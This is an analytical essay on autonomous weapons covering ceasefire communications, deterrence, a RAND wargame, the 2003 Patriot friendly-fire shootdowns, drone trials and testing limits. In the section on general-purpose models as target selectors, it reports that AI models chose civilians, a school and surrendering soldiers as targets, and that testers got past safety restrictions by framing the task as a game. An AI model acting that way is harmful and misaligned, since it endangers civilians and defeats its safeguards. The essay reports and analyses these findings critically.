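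Designers can respond to the problem of outdated rules by writing cautious ones. A drone boat that only films intruders will never disable the wrong cutter, but it will also never stop an intruder. Cautious rules can become outdated too. A system ordered to hold fire during a truce may be out of contact when the enemy breaks the truce, and it will then correctly follow its orders and do nothing while its own side's ships are under attack.

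### Whether people do better

Much of the argument depends on comparing autonomous systems with people, who have a mixed record. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, recalls Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet watch officer who received a computer warning of an American nuclear attack in 1983 and correctly reported it as a malfunction. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the US Navy was using depth charges to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to the surface. Three officers aboard voted on whether to fire a nuclear torpedo, and Vasili Arkhipov's vote against firing prevented the launch.

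Both stories suggest that people can set aside a procedure that doesn't fit the situation, though it is not reassuring that B-59's officers needed a vote. People also depart from their orders by using more violence, and Leys points out that nervous soldiers at a front line can start a skirmish that no government wanted. A fair comparison would have to count the times human judgement made things worse as well as the famous times it helped, and nobody has such a count.

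Another objection is that machines have improved. In 2021 Horowitz and Scharre wrote that even the most advanced AI systems could not understand broad guidance. Given an order to defend a claim without starting a war, today's language models can explain sensibly what it implies for a coastguard cutter. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) treats the spread of modern AI into more kinds of military settings as more urgent than autonomy itself. It cites reports that the US military used the language model Claude in the Iran war, through the Maven system.

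A language model can interpret an order correctly in conversation and still not act on it as an officer would. *Human vs. Machine* (2024) compared language models with 107 national security experts in a wargame about a fictional US-China crisis and reported differences in their behavior. The models were from 2024, so the size of those differences is weak evidence of how far current models differ from experts.

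A more lasting problem is that interpretation doesn't supply missing facts. A submersible that interpreted its admiral's intentions perfectly could still attack after the ceasefire because it hadn't received the news. It could hold fire whenever a truce seemed possible, but then the admiral couldn't rely on it to attack. The newer models therefore weaken the claim that machines can't interpret guidance, but not the claim about lost communications.

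### New Orleans and the lost link

The standard reply to the claim about lost communications is that human forces have always had the same trouble, as Horowitz and Scharre themselves acknowledge. Their example is the Battle of New Orleans in the War of 1812, which American and British troops fought because news of the peace treaty travelled slowly. Negotiators had signed the treaty in Ghent on 24 December 1814, and the main battle took place on 8 January 1815. (Horowitz and Scharre say that the treaty had already ended the war. Strictly it hadn't, since the US Senate did not ratify it until February.)

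The troops at New Orleans fit the definition as closely as the submersible does. They saw an enemy army, had orders to fight it, and fought it well.

Human forces have more ways to learn of a truce. A ship can arrive with a newspaper, an enemy officer can come forward under a white flag, or a prisoner can mention the news. If five such channels each had an independent 50% chance of working, word would get through about 97% of the time. A submersible with a single radio link that was equally reliable would learn of the truce only half the time. People can disbelieve what they hear, though. Leys mentions the Japanese soldiers who went on fighting long after the Second World War. They were few and mostly harmless, so Japan could still credibly promise peace. He doubts that a government could make the same promise about autonomous submarines.

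### A missile test during the Cuban missile crisis

A case from October 1962 is harder to reconcile with the view that people adapt, because the people involved were not cut off at the front. The political scientist Scott Sagan uncovered it for his 1993 book *The Limits of Safety*, and Michael Krepon quotes his account in *Organizations, Accidents, and Nuclear Weapons* (Arms Control Wonk, 2010).

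When the Cuban missile crisis began, an Atlas intercontinental missile stood ready at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California for a test flight that the Air Force had scheduled for that week. Strategic Air Command took control of the base's launch sites, fitted nine other missiles with nuclear warheads and, according to Inkstick's *How Vandenberg Became a One Stop Shop for Peace Activists*, aimed them at the Soviet Union and its allies. The test missile stayed unarmed and on schedule. At four in the morning on 26 October, the base launched it over the Pacific without further orders from political leaders in Washington, who were watching the alert status of Soviet missiles in Cuba and didn't know about the test.

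No autonomous machine took part, but the launch plan worked like the rule s(x): launch if the missile is ready and the date has come. The crisis had changed c completely, because a missile launched from a base full of newly armed missiles could look like the start of a war. Krepon notes that Moscow fortunately had no warning satellite that could have detected the launch.

Krepon doesn't know why nobody stopped the test. He suggests that the base commander may not have connected it with the crisis, or may have wanted to send the Kremlin a message. If the commander didn't make the connection, then Horowitz and Scharre describe an ability that people have but don't reliably use. People carrying out a routine that their superiors approved before a crisis may follow it much as a machine would.

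However, an autonomous submersible can be harder to stop than the people who conducted the launch. A telephone call would have stopped the test at any time before ignition, if one person in Washington had known to make it. A commander may know exactly what a submersible is about to do and still have no way to contact it.

### Judgement and institutions

If routine can override human judgement, the organisation around a machine may matter as much as the machine. Jon Lindsay argues more broadly in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) that AI has succeeded in commerce because commercial institutions provide plenty of data, many chances to practise, and the rule of law. War, by contrast, is rare, unpredictable and confusing, and no authority enforces the rules. Automation also requires people to state their goals clearly, which is difficult in politics.

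Lindsay revives the computer scientist David Parnas's objections to the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American plan to shoot down ballistic missiles automatically. Parnas, who resigned from an advisory panel on the plan in the 1980s, held that nobody could write precise requirements for circumstances that were certain to change, or test the software under realistic conditions before its first use. He said military software became reliable because people kept repairing it in the field. The Navy flew programmers to its ships by helicopter, and debugging notes covered the walls of computer trucks in Vietnam. A war of 30 to 90 minutes would leave no time for such repairs.

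One can see a ceasefire as a change of requirements during an operation. Somebody has to notice that the old rule no longer serves its purpose, decide on a new one and send it to the system. A staff officer can do this in minutes if the system is connected. If the link is cut, nobody can operate the system or change its rule.

Lindsay predicts that armed forces will mostly use AI where institutions keep conditions stable. The thousands of guided drones in Ukraine are only a partial counterexample. The scenes their cameras record change constantly, but the political context has stayed much the same for most of the war, because both governments want their forces to hit enemy vehicles. In the South China Sea, the ships look the same from week to week, but what leaders want done about them can change overnight. A commander could therefore learn little from a good record in Ukraine about how the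 same software would perform in a standoff between navies at peace.

### When leaders want their hands tied

Horowitz and Scharre treat tied hands as a drawback, but leaders sometimes want to limit their own choices. Sacks (2023), in *A Framework for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Deterrence*, draws on the political scientist James Fearon, who described "tying hands" as a way for a government to make a threat believable. The United States did something similar in 1961, when it sent an Army brigade to West Berlin so that a Soviet attack on the city would be certain to draw the United States in.

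Autonomous weapons can deter an attack by making a military response more certain. Suppose an aggressor would gain 10 units by seizing an island unopposed and lose 30 if it met force. If it thinks there is a 20% chance that the defending president will fight, the expected value of attacking is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30, or 2 units, so it attacks. Above a 25% chance, it would expect to lose more than it gained. A blockade of autonomous ships that fire at anything crossing a line would raise the chance of meeting force to nearly 100%, so the aggressor would not attack.

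The same certainty is dangerous when somebody crosses the line for another reason. A president could let a lost ship go, but the blockade would fire on it. If there is a 2% chance each month that a foreign ship crosses the line by mistake, the chance of at least one mistaken crossing within a year is about 22%.

Sacks finds the arrangement most stable when the weapons behave predictably and the opponent knows it. If the weapons are predictable but the warning doesn't get through, the leader is bound without having deterred anyone. Leys describes an extreme version, in which American weapons in South Korea would strike the North automatically if enough of its troops crossed the border. To convince South Korea that the United States wouldn't back out, the weapons would have to cut off communication with American commanders once a strike was triggered. A software fault or a large North Korean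 exercise could then start a war that nobody wanted.

Leys also draws on the strategist Thomas Schelling's point that coercion requires assurances as well as threats. An opponent must believe that it will suffer if it attacks and that it will be safe if it doesn't. Weapons that nobody can recall strengthen the threat but weaken the assurance, which is a disadvantage once both sides want to stop fighting.

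American leaders may decide against deploying autonomous weapons in a crisis. Harvard's Belfer Center judges that they would probably limit such weapons in a Chinese blockade of Taiwan, because of the risk of escalation and the difficulty of seeing how advanced models reach their decisions. If so, Horowitz and Scharre's conclusion that these weapons tie leaders' hands is best read as applying only if leaders choose to deploy them, and their argument is itself a reason for leaders not to do so.

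### RAND's wargame

Because there are so few real cases, researchers have turned to wargames. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong, John Yurchak and colleagues, reports on a wargame from RAND, an American research organisation. In the scenario, as Wong describes it in *The Serious Side of Gaming* (RAND, 2020), China is the dominant power in its region, and the United States, Japan and South Korea are trying to balance against it. All four have AI and autonomous systems. The researchers wanted to know whether decisions made at machine speed would cause escalation to happen just as fast.

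Players used their systems' autonomy settings to send messages. They showed resolve and commitment by handing more control to the machines, in effect choosing to tie their own hands, much as Sacks's theory would suggest. But the speed of the systems then led to escalation that the players hadn't intended, which Wong described as happening "in ways that humans didn't expect and couldn't manage".

The conflict grew until people died, although the designers had speculated that robots might destroy only each other and that nobody would care much. Wong said the first deaths "really raised the temperature" and that the game was different afterwards. This fits Leys's guess that losing a drone matters less than losing a pilot, but it also suggests that a conflict between machines may not stay limited to machines.

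Leys also feared that South Korea would doubt America's commitment if robots replaced the soldiers on its border. But RAND found in its game that replacing crewed systems with uncrewed ones might not look like a weaker commitment, although crewed systems may still be better at deterring an attack.

The report also concludes that machines will probably be worse than people at understanding the signals involved in deterrence, especially signals of de-escalation. Sacks offers the plausible explanation that designers often build such systems to decide quickly and exploit any opening. When an enemy ship slows down and turns away, a human captain may see an offer to stop fighting, while software that looks for openings may register an easier target. In the notation above, the ship's turn is part of x and carries information about c, but the software has no rule for using it to infer c.

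RAND calls the report exploratory, and the game can't show how often such escalation would occur. A scenario that escalates in only 1 of every 20 runs could still escalate in a single run. The designers also had to decide how the imaginary machines would behave, and faster or more aggressive rules would presumably have produced more escalation. War on the Rocks distinguishes exploratory games from analytic ones, in which researchers control the variables and run the game many times to test a hypothesis. RAND's game is useful for revealing possibilities that the players hadn't thought of, such as using autonomy settings as a signal. It can't show whether crews would have escalated less than machines, because no matching group played the crisis with crews alone.

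Other researchers think the literature as a whole focuses too much on danger. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* argues that most work on AI and future war concentrates on risk and ethics and neglects the advantages in bargaining. For example, governments that can process more information might recognise a rival's offer sooner. Horowitz himself wrote in 2026 that researchers still lack the evidence to assess empirically how AI affects strategic stability, and that psychology and organisations will shape the outcome more than the technology does.

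### What an opponent can infer

An unwanted attack does further harm if the other side thinks it was deliberate. Horowitz and Scharre ask how a government should interpret an autonomous system firing on its forces, since the enemy's leaders could have intended the attack as a message or could have wanted to stop it, and the wreckage looks the same in both cases. A weapon that works correctly leaves even fewer clues that the attack was unwanted than a faulty one does, because it hits the kind of target its side would choose on purpose.

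Return to the cruiser in the Strait of Malacca, and suppose that Chinese leaders had put the chance that Washington secretly wanted to wreck the ceasefire at 20%. If Washington did want that, the chance of an attack during the talks was 50%. If it didn't, a stray weapon might still attack, and what China should conclude depends on how likely that was:

| Chance of an attack by a stray weapon | Chance that the attack was deliberate |
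|---|---|
| 0.5% | 96% |
| 5% | 71% |
| 20% | 38% |

When a side has more weapons out of contact, an attack is weaker evidence of what its leaders intend. That could calm a crisis if both governments know about these weapons and want peace. Leys imagines a Russian air-defence battery on the Syrian border that shoots down a Turkish jet. Russia blames its autonomous targeting system, and nobody can check the claim. The United States, which doesn't want a war over the incident, can use the possible malfunction as a reason to call for inspections instead of retaliation, whether or not the claim is true.

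A government that meant to attack would blame the machine just as an innocent one would, so the statement alone shouldn't change the other side's estimate. The figures in the table also assume that China knows how many submersibles are out of contact, which is the sort of fact that navies keep secret.

American officials could try to prove their innocence by handing over the submersible's orders and software, but China would then know how to evade every other submersible of the same type. The logs might settle the question, but they are aboard the submersible, which nobody can contact. In the clash that opens Leys's scenario, an American drone attacks a Chinese air-defence system. Both machines and their records are destroyed, so neither government can establish why the first shot was fired.

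## Failures recorded in trials and in combat

Two American Patriot batteries shot down friendly aircraft in 2003. These shootdowns are among the best-documented failures of a highly automated weapon because investigators had recorded data, wreckage and crews they could question. None of that evidence would survive a clash in which two machines destroyed each other. The official findings only partly support citing the shootdowns as a warning about machines in unfamiliar conditions, as people who write about autonomous weapons often do.

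### What the Army built the Patriot to do

The US Army designed the Patriot to shoot down aircraft, and from 1988 upgraded it to hit short-range ballistic missiles as well. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, worked on the system for over 35 years. He explains in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that the Patriot fires in semi-automatic mode only if an operator authorizes the shot, and in automatic mode unless an operator stops it.

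Engineers adapted the Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. The Patriot works lower down, where the sky is more cluttered and mistakes are more likely. When the Army introduced it in 1984, it told crews not to use automatic mode. But crews used it against Iraqi missiles in the 1991 Gulf War, and according to Hawley, the apparent success led the Army to trust it too much.

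In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriots were assigned to stop ballistic missiles. They had no assigned role against aircraft, though they could fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon. The panel considered the missile defence a substantial success. Patriots engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none caused damage or deaths.

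American Patriot units made 11 engagements in total, two of them against friendly aircraft. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days, so Patriots shot down a friendly aircraft in only about 1 of every 20,000 sorties, but 18% of their engagements were mistakes. If Iraq had fired 900 missiles at defended areas and the Patriots had made the same two mistakes, only about 0.2% of the engagements would have been wrong. The panel said that the largely automatic procedures suited heavy missile attacks but were a poor match for a sky full of friendly aircraft.

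### The Tornado

Early on 23 March 2003, local time, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile heading for the battery, and the battery's crew fired. The Tornado's pilot and navigator died instantly. *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the UK Ministry of Defence's summary of the Royal Air Force inquiry, lists faults in the classification rules, the identification equipment, the battery's deployment and the crew's training.

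The Patriot's computer classified objects by comparing their flight path and other characteristics with stored criteria. Programmers had based the criteria for anti-radiation missiles on models from all over the world, which made them so broad that a Tornado beginning its descent met them. The inquiry said they should have been tighter and based on the weapons that Iraq was known to have. Tighter criteria would probably have excluded the Tornado, but they would also have made the Patriot more likely to fail to recognize a missile that nobody knew Iraq had.

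The battery also had identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment, which sends an aircraft a coded radio query that its transponder should answer automatically. The battery could send queries in an encrypted mode called Mode 4, but the Tornado didn't reply. The inquiry concluded that the Tornado's transponder had a fault, most likely a failed power supply, and that the cockpit may have shown no warning. Ground crew had found the transponder working before take-off, but there was no firm evidence that it answered any query during flight.

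All coalition aircraft also used Mode 1, which is unencrypted, but the battery hadn't loaded the codes for it. The inquiry said the missing codes made the accident more likely. But if the transponder had lost all power, it probably couldn't have answered in Mode 1 either.

The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. They lacked the wider picture of air traffic that might have helped them recognize the Tornado. The inquiry calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was working without its normal links to other units, not that the computer fired without the crew.

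The inquiry thought that the missing equipment might also have made it harder to get the Mode 1 codes. Safeguards that share a cause of failure give much less protection than they seem to. Suppose the air picture, Mode 1 and Mode 4 each fail 1 time in 100. If the failures are independent, all three fail at once in 1 case in a million. If the air picture and Mode 1 always fail together because they depend on the same equipment, all three fail in 1 case in 10,000.

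The Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, but taught them little about recognizing false alarms. The British inquiry says that the crew had about a minute to decide. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) puts the time available at under 10 seconds. In a minute the crew could have called the neighbouring battery, which they could hardly have done in 10 seconds. The British figure is probably better because the inquiry had the aircraft's data recorder and witness statements from both countries, though the two figures may measure different intervals.

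US Central Command, which ran the war, blamed the misidentification on the transponder. It found that the crew had followed the rules and had not been negligent, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). A Mode 4 reply would have prevented the shootdown. But transponders fail, and the British inquiry better explains why one such failure was enough to kill two people.

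### The Hornet

On 2 April 2003, a Patriot missile shot down an American F/A-18 Hornet near Karbala in central Iraq and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. According to Central Command's summary of its investigation, described in the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), a Patriot battery mistook the Hornet for an Iraqi missile and notified a command centre, which also labelled it a missile. Seconds later, a second battery made the same mistake and concluded that the missile was heading for it. The matching reports made everyone more confident, and the command centre ordered a launch. The summary doesn't explain why the batteries and the command centre mistook an aircraft for a missile, which flies faster.

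Matching reports from two batteries are strong evidence only if their errors are independent. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an object is a missile, and each battery reports a missile 95% of the time when there is one and 5% of the time when there isn't. One report raises the probability to about 68%, and a second independent report raises it to about 98%. If both batteries run the same software and receive the same misleading signal, the probability stays at about 68% after the second report.

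Hawley's 2017 account is different. After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted time to double-check before any launch, so batteries kept their launchers on standby while their computers stayed in automatic mode. Radar interference then produced a false ballistic missile track. An officer at the command centre ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them, but because the computer was in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's seeker searched for the missile and found the Hornet instead.

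These accounts conflict. Central Command said that the batteries detected the Hornet and the command centre ordered a launch, but Hawley said that the track was false and the officer didn't mean to fire. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* cites a third version, from a 2019 report by the Center for Naval Analyses, in which an operator approved the computer's recommendation to fire "without independent scrutiny". Hawley's account explains the most, and his team read documents from the official inquiries, but he published it 14 years after the event. The Defense Science Board said that there was often too little data to establish exact causes.

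### Were the conditions unfamiliar?

The mix of aircraft and missiles in 2003 was very different from the one the Patriot's automatic procedures suited. This resembles label shift, but the Patriot's software followed written rules and was not trained on data.

The Army had seen the same kind of mistake before the war. Boese reports in *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* that Patriots targeted friendly aircraft twice in an exercise in March 2000 and made simulated attacks on friendly forces in another in April 2002. According to Hawley, a series of operational tests had shown that the software could misclassify aircraft, but developers hadn't fully fixed the problem and crews didn't learn about it in training. Mode 4 had also performed poorly in many exercises, and the Defense Science Board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it.

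Tests of the Patriot had found this failure, but the Army went to war without correcting it.

The conditions were arguably more unfamiliar to the crews than to the computer. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years and lost some of the skills needed to keep track of aircraft. The Army's inquiry criticized their training as "rote drills". Hawley calls the crews' skills brittle in the same sense as the software.

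The Army later taught crews to question the computer's classifications, but Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar incidents still occurred in tests, particularly when events did not follow the test script. According to Brookings, Army rules now require crews to use manual mode against aircraft, while crews typically use automatic mode against ballistic and anti-radiation missiles. These rules might not have saved either aircraft, because the computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile and the Hornet as a ballistic missile.

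Kuwaiti air defences shot down three American F-15Es on the morning of 2 March 2026, local time, during attacks by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones, according to CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026). All six crew members survived. CENTCOM gave no cause in the announcement and did not mention automation, so the resemblance to the 2003 Patriot cases may be superficial.

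### Heat, wind and boats that stopped

In July 2026, the US Army held a 10-day exercise at Fort Irwin in California's Mojave Desert to demonstrate drones and AI applications in combat. The Russian newspaper Moskovsky Komsomolets, summarizing a Wall Street Journal report, wrote that servers overheated as temperatures reached 43°C, and that batteries drained quickly and wouldn't recharge. Soldiers draped T-shirts soaked in iced water over faulty antennas. The heat forced an Anduril aircraft to land, and a Theiss UAV Solutions drone took about 10 minutes to launch after a long recharge.

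Strong gusts also caused trouble, and drones lost contact with their operators when they flew behind ridges. To avoid losing drones, soldiers flew them for only half their maximum flight time. This can reduce the time a drone spends watching by more than half. For example, a drone that can fly for 40 minutes and takes 5 minutes to travel each way can watch for 30 minutes. If the flight lasts only 20 minutes, it can watch for 10, so a commander needs three times as many flights for the same coverage.

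A Russian newspaper has an interest in publicizing American failures, but the account is plausible, and most of the problems it describes are hardware limits. An overheated server or a flat battery would stop a drone however well its developers had trained it, and a radio link behind a mountain fails because of the terrain. The newspaper also mentions problems with AI but gives no details that would show whether a model made bad decisions or its computer overheated.

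Engineers could often tell whether heat caused a failure by saving the sensor data and later rerunning the same software on it, using a cool, fully powered computer. If the software gave the right answer, the heat was probably to blame. If it made the same mistake, the fault would be in the software or the sensor data. A camera that blurs in the heat would still be a mixed case, because the hardware fault would have given the model images unlike those it was trained on.

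The Mojave is hot every July, so the Army could have predicted the heat. More training images won't help hardware that fails in expected weather, which needs better cooling or a narrower operating envelope.

A US Navy trial off California in May 2025 is harder to classify. In November, the Wall Street Journal reported that more than a dozen autonomous boats had stopped during the trial. Anduril, whose software was involved, described such setbacks as a normal part of developing weapons. The stops alone don't show that a learned model was operating in unfamiliar conditions. A boat may also stop because its engine has failed, its software has a bug, or its designers programmed it to stop when it receives a command it can't process. In the last case, stopping would be a safety measure that worked, though a motionless boat can endanger other vessels.

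### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026, a small Russian Molniya drone killed a 19-year-old student and two men at a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. Kramer (2026), in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, reports the findings of a New York Times investigation. People programmed the drone to fly to a particular petrol station. Once it was close, software chose the exact object to hit, most likely propane tanks, which its developers had trained it to recognize.

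Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* reports that the drone failed to clear an apartment building on its way to the tanks, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering below.

The evidence suggests that nobody was steering the drone. Ukrainian officials said it flew in a group of about six drones that transmitted no radio signals and had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. Investigators found small Nvidia computers inside. The computer from the fatal strike was unencrypted, so they could examine the stored terrain images that kept the drone on course and the code that listed the types of target.

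Most of this evidence comes from one side in the war. Reporters saw wreckage from two other drones, and Nvidia confirmed that their photographs showed one of its computers. But Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of the investigation, notes that the original article doesn't show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three civilians. The computer alone can't prove autonomy, because the same model could run software that follows a target a pilot has already picked. The missing antennas and the radio silence are better evidence of autonomy, unless the drone was trailing a fibre-optic cable.

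Even if every detail is right, how much the software decided is debatable. If the target was the petrol station, a person selected it and the software only chose where to aim, but if it was an individual tank, the software selected the target. Either way, nobody could have intervened during the final approach.

The drone failed in that it hit a wall instead of its target, but wind, a damaged wing, a badly planned route or a navigation software error could each explain that. The three deaths do not show that the drone met conditions unlike its training data. Ukrainian air-defence officials say Russia has been aiming these drones at civilian objects such as pumps and propane tanks. If they are right, people chose to attack a petrol station, and a drone that worked perfectly might have killed as many people or more.

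Distribution shift may have caused the crash. A Ukrainian drone expert told Kramer that the software had been trained in virtual reality, and a simulated city may differ from a real one in ways that affect how the software performs. To show that this caused the crash, investigators would need the drone's flight log or camera images, and a record of how the same software performed in conditions similar to its training.

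Tom's Hardware reports that people in Zaporizhzhia have since put up plastic sheeting at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse such drones' image recognition. If drones that used to hit exposed tanks start missing the covered ones, that would be much stronger evidence of a failure caused by changed inputs than the crash into the wall was.

### General-purpose models as target selectors

The American startup Vals AI tested whether leading American and Chinese AI models could tell military from civilian targets in simulated autonomous operations. According to the Azerbaijani news site Minval, the models chose targets from drone and satellite images with almost no objections, and often picked civilians, ambulances, and wounded or surrendering soldiers. In one scenario, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 selected a school in the Iranian city of Minab 70% of the time.

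The 70% figure is alarming but hard to interpret, because Minval does not give the number of runs. If it was 7 out of 10, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 93%, whereas 700 out of 1,000 would narrow the range to about 67% to 73%. The number of buildings to choose from also matters, because a model guessing at random would choose the school half the time if there were two and a tenth of the time if there were ten. Vals AI presumably wrote some scenarios because they were difficult, so the rate for one of them can't serve as an error rate for ordinary targeting.

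The results also don't distinguish between a model that fails to recognize a school from above and one that recognizes the school but selects it anyway. Minval reports that testers easily got around safety restrictions by presenting the task as a computer game, and that most models continued after receiving information about casualties. Both findings concern which instructions models follow rather than what they recognize. Better training images might help a model identify schools, but they wouldn't stop it from following an order to attack surrendering soldiers.

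Neither finding establishes distribution shift, because Vals AI would need to compare the same model's accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar pictures to show that. General-purpose models were also not designed to select targets, so one could argue that they fail at a task nobody had approved them for. That is a good reason not to use them for it, whatever causes the errors. The US military reportedly used Claude through Maven in the Iran war, so the concern is not just hypothetical.

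Those reports don't show that Claude or any other software chose the real school in Minab, where Minval says an American strike killed more than 150 civilians. On 11 March 2026, Michigan Public (2026) carried an NPR report that video from Iranian state media appeared to show Tomahawk missiles hitting a compound that included the school. Iranian state media also published pictures of Tomahawk parts. At the time, the White House said that the investigation was still under way and that the United States does not target civilians.

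A Tomahawk normally flies to a location people have given it, so identifying the missile doesn't explain why it hit a school. Somebody may have used an old map, misjudged a satellite picture or relied on a software recommendation, and the evidence public in March is consistent with all three explanations. The Vals AI test can't show which of these happened either, because it shows what a model chose in a simulation run after the strike.

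### Causes and missing evidence

| Case | What happened | Best-supported cause | Evidence of distribution shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado, 2003 | Patriot crew shot down a friendly aircraft | Broad rules, failed transponder, missing communications and poor training | Partial: far more aircraft than missiles, but the fault was known |
| Hornet, 2003 | Patriot shot down a friendly aircraft | Disputed: misclassified aircraft, or a false track and a misunderstood order | Weak |
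| Navy boats, 2025 | Boats stopped during a trial | Not established | None public |
| Fort Irwin, 2026 | Drones and servers failed | Heat, wind, weak batteries and blocked radio links | None for learned behaviour |
| Zaporizhzhia, 2026 | Drone hit a wall and killed three civilians | People sent it to a petrol station; cause of the crash unknown | Possible, but unproven |
| Vals AI test | Models selected civilians and a school | Poor recognition, willingness to comply, or both | Not tested |
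| Minab, 2026 | Missiles hit a compound that included a school | Not established as of March 2026 | None public |

None of these cases is a clear example of a learned system failing because conditions had changed. The Air Force's experimental missile detector, which did badly when the sensor and viewing angle changed, is a better example, but it was not used in combat. The table also contains no case of a weapon correctly carrying out an order that a ceasefire had made wrong. That is weak evidence that such failures are rare, because few autonomous weapons have been out of contact when a truce began. Even if there had been 20 such occasions and no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14%.

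Secrecy hides much of the evidence. The Defense Science Board's full report on the Patriot is classified, and Central Command took more than 20 months to release its summary on the Hornet. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) describes how Ukraine's reported 2024 test of fully autonomous quadcopters became public two years later, and only through the manufacturer. A company is more likely to publicize a test that killed enemy soldiers than one in which its drones hit nothing.

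Physical evidence is also selective. Investigators found some of the Russian drones in Zaporizhzhia largely intact because they had failed to explode, while those that exploded destroyed much of the evidence. A drone that hits a petrol station attracts reporters, but one that flies past a tank and crashes in a field may never be recorded.

There is also usually no count of successful uses. The Patriot is an exception, because the Pentagon published the number of sorties and engagements, which works out to one mistaken shootdown per 20,000 sorties. No comparable figures exist for the Molniya. One strike killed three people, but the system's failure rate would be very different if it had flown 10 times than if it had flown 1,000 times.

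## Whether testing can remove the risk

Few autonomous weapons have a combat record long enough to show how often they fail, so armed forces rely largely on tests. Scharre argues that testing can make failures rarer but can't rule them out, and that the remaining failures are more dangerous when nobody can stop the weapon. He grants that the weapon works well, and lawfully, under most conditions. His argument runs as follows:

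1. A complex system has too many possible states for anyone to test them all.
2. War brings conditions that nobody tested, partly because the enemy looks for them.
3. Identical copies of a weapon share the same flaws.
4. If nobody can intervene, a failing weapon goes on doing harm until its mission ends or it runs out of ammunition.
5. Autonomous weapons therefore carry a different kind of risk from equivalent semi-autonomous weapons, even if they fail less often.

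### More combinations than anyone can test

A weapon whose behaviour depends on 30 yes-or-no conditions, such as whether it is raining and whether the radio link works, can face about 1.07 billion combinations. Testers who tried one a second would need 34 years to get through them all.

Testers can find some faults without trying every combination of the 30 conditions. Eight well-chosen tests can include every combination of settings for any two conditions, so they would expose any fault that always occurs when two particular settings coincide. The Pentagon's Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) recommends statistical planning of this general kind in its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026). But a fault that needs eight particular settings at once occurs in only 1 combination in 256, so eight tests would very probably miss it.

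Large programs also contain many ordinary coding mistakes. Scharre cites estimates that rigorous testing can reduce these to 0.1 to 0.5 per 1,000 lines. At that rate, the F-35 fighter, with over 20 million lines of code, would still have 2,000 to 10,000 errors, though most might never matter. NASA eliminated errors from the space shuttle's software, but the shuttle had only about 500,000 lines, and Scharre thinks the method takes too much labour for programs with millions.

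Testing can itself create a weakness in learned systems. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) describes a weapon trained on many climates but tested only in temperate parts of Europe. If its developers keep adjusting the model to improve those test results, they may fit it too closely to European conditions. It could then do badly in the tropics, even though its training data included them.

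### Normal accidents

Scharre also draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, whose theory of "normal accidents" concerns systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. In a complex system, parts affect each other in ways that the designers didn't foresee and the operators can't easily see. In a tightly coupled system, a fault in one part spreads quickly and leaves people little time to respond. Perrow concluded that systems with both properties will eventually have serious accidents, however carefully people run them.

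The textbook example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Moisture from a leaky seal got into an unrelated system, which shut off two cooling pumps. Emergency pumps started, but someone had left a necessary valve closed, and a repair tag hid the light that showed it was closed. As pressure rose, a relief valve opened and stuck, and its indicator light failed too. All this took 13 seconds, but the operators didn't find the closed valve for eight minutes or the stuck one for two hours and 20 minutes. Each fault would have been simple to prevent.

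A weapon that detects, classifies and attacks within a second leaves even less time to correct a mistake. Having a person approve each attack loosens the coupling, because one mistake no longer leads straight to the next. UNIDIR's *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016) applies Perrow's theory to autonomous weapons and cautions that pairing people with machines would not prevent accidents on its own. Automation can make it hard for the person to work out what the machine is doing.

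The claim that accidents are inevitable over a long enough period is true of anything with a fixed chance of failing, so it doesn't show whether a particular weapon is too dangerous to use. A weapon with a 10% chance of an accident each year has a 65% chance of at least one in ten years. For a weapon with a 0.1% chance each year, the ten-year chance is about 1%. An armed force could reasonably accept the second weapon and reject the first.

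People are bad at estimating such rates. After the space shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman found that NASA's engineers estimated the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 flights, while its managers estimated it at 1 in 100,000. NASA lost a second shuttle fewer than 100 missions later.

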